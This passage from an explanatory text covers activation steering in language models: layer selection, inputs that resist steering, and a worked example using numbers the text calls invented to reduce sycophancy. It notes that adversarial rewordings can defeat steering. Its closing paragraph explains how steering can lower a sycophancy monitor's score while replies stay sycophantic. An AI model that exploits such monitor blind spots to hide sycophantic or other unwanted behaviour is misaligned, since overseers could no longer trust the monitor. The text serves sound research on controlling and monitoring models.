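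This also makes the gains weaker evidence of control over a model's character. Once a classifier has identified which answer matches the trait, a developer can output that answer without steering. However, a language model rated the written explanations as supporting the trait more strongly after steering. Its average rating rose from 0.475 to 0.640 in Llama and from 0.344 to 0.449 in Aya. No people checked these ratings.

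### Inputs that resist steering

Steering can fail on many questions even when it works on average. In Gadgil and colleagues' test, steering at the best fixed layer failed on a quarter of the questions for Llama 2 7B and a sixth for Qwen 1.5 14B. On those questions, steering more strongly had no effect or made the matching answer less likely. Predicting the best layer for each question reduced the failures to about 15% of questions for both models.

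Some answers did not change whichever layers were steered. Nelwan and Wicaksono found 206 test cases in which the unsteered model strongly preferred the opposite answer. In 155 of these cases, none of their methods changed the answer, even a search through every set of three layers. The search used fixed strengths, so other strengths or vectors might have worked.

Steering more layers does not reliably help. One method steered the same layers for every question, choosing those with the largest average effects. When it steered one layer, it turned 12 correct answers into wrong ones across 2,400 tests. With five layers, it made 249 correct answers wrong and corrected only 228 wrong ones. Stronger steering also damaged the text in some cases, mostly for one trait in Llama, where the number of severe failures rose from 30 with three layers to 624 with five.

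Small changes in wording can also make steering fail. Le and Le searched for rewordings that made the steered model least likely to give the matching answer. In the worst case, the share of questions on which steering still helped fell by 64%. Ordinary typos should do less harm than these rewordings, but the weakness is serious if users have a reason to defeat the steering.

### A worked selection

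Suppose a developer wants to reduce sycophancy in a 32-layer chat model, with layers numbered 0 to 31. They follow Raj's procedure, except that they score only reductions and test the model's abilities at more than one layer. The numbers below are invented. Without steering, the model gives the sycophantic answer an average probability of 0.62.

The developer builds a vector at every layer from 900 pairs of answers. They then use 300 other questions to measure the difference between strengths of +1 and −1:

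| Layer | 4 | 8 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in probability | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The largest difference in the full scan is at layer 14, so the window covers layers 10 to 18. Within it, layer 15 can lower the probability by up to 0.22 and layer 14 by up to 0.18. Choosing by behaviour alone would favour layer 15. The developer keeps both and measures abilities, with a budget of 3 points:

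| Layer | Strength | Fall in sycophancy | Lower bound, worst ability test | Within budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | −1 | 0.12 | −1.9 | yes |
| 14 | −1.5 | 0.16 | −2.7 | yes |
| 14 | −2 | 0.18 | −4.4 | no |
| 15 | −1 | 0.13 | −2.2 | yes |
| 15 | −1.5 | 0.18 | −3.6 | no |
| 15 | −2 | 0.22 | −6.1 | no |

Layer 14 at strength −1.5 gives the largest reduction within the budget. With a budget of 4 points, layer 15 would give a larger one, so the best layer depends partly on how much damage the developer will accept.

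The developer now keeps the setting fixed and tests it on 300 new questions, where sycophancy falls by 0.15 (95% interval 0.11 to 0.19). On new ability questions, the worst lower bound is −2.8 points, which still passes. The developer also runs a maths test that played no part in the selection. If it shows a large loss, the setting fails for a model that has to do maths, and the developer needs new test questions before trying another setting.

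For the random-direction control, the developer draws 20 random vectors, scales them to the same length as the real one, and applies them at layer 14. They change sycophancy by between −0.03 and +0.02. The real vector has a larger effect than all 20, which would happen about once in 21 tries if its direction were no better than a random one. More random vectors would make the test stricter, and vectors computed from randomly swapped labels would check whether the result depends on the labels.

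Sycophancy falls by 0.15 on average, but it rises on 72 of the 300 new questions and falls on the other 228. The developer reads the 72 to see whether they share a topic or format. The developer then has people rate free-form replies with and without steering, because a change in multiple-choice answers may not carry over to ordinary conversation.

If the model also has a sycophancy monitor at layer 19, the developer has to test it again with steering on. The effect of subtracting the vector at layer 14 can persist in the residual stream and lower the monitor's score even when the reply is still sycophantic. Moving the monitor to layer 13 would avoid this within a single pass through the model, but text already generated under steering could still affect the score, and the probe may be less accurate at that layer.
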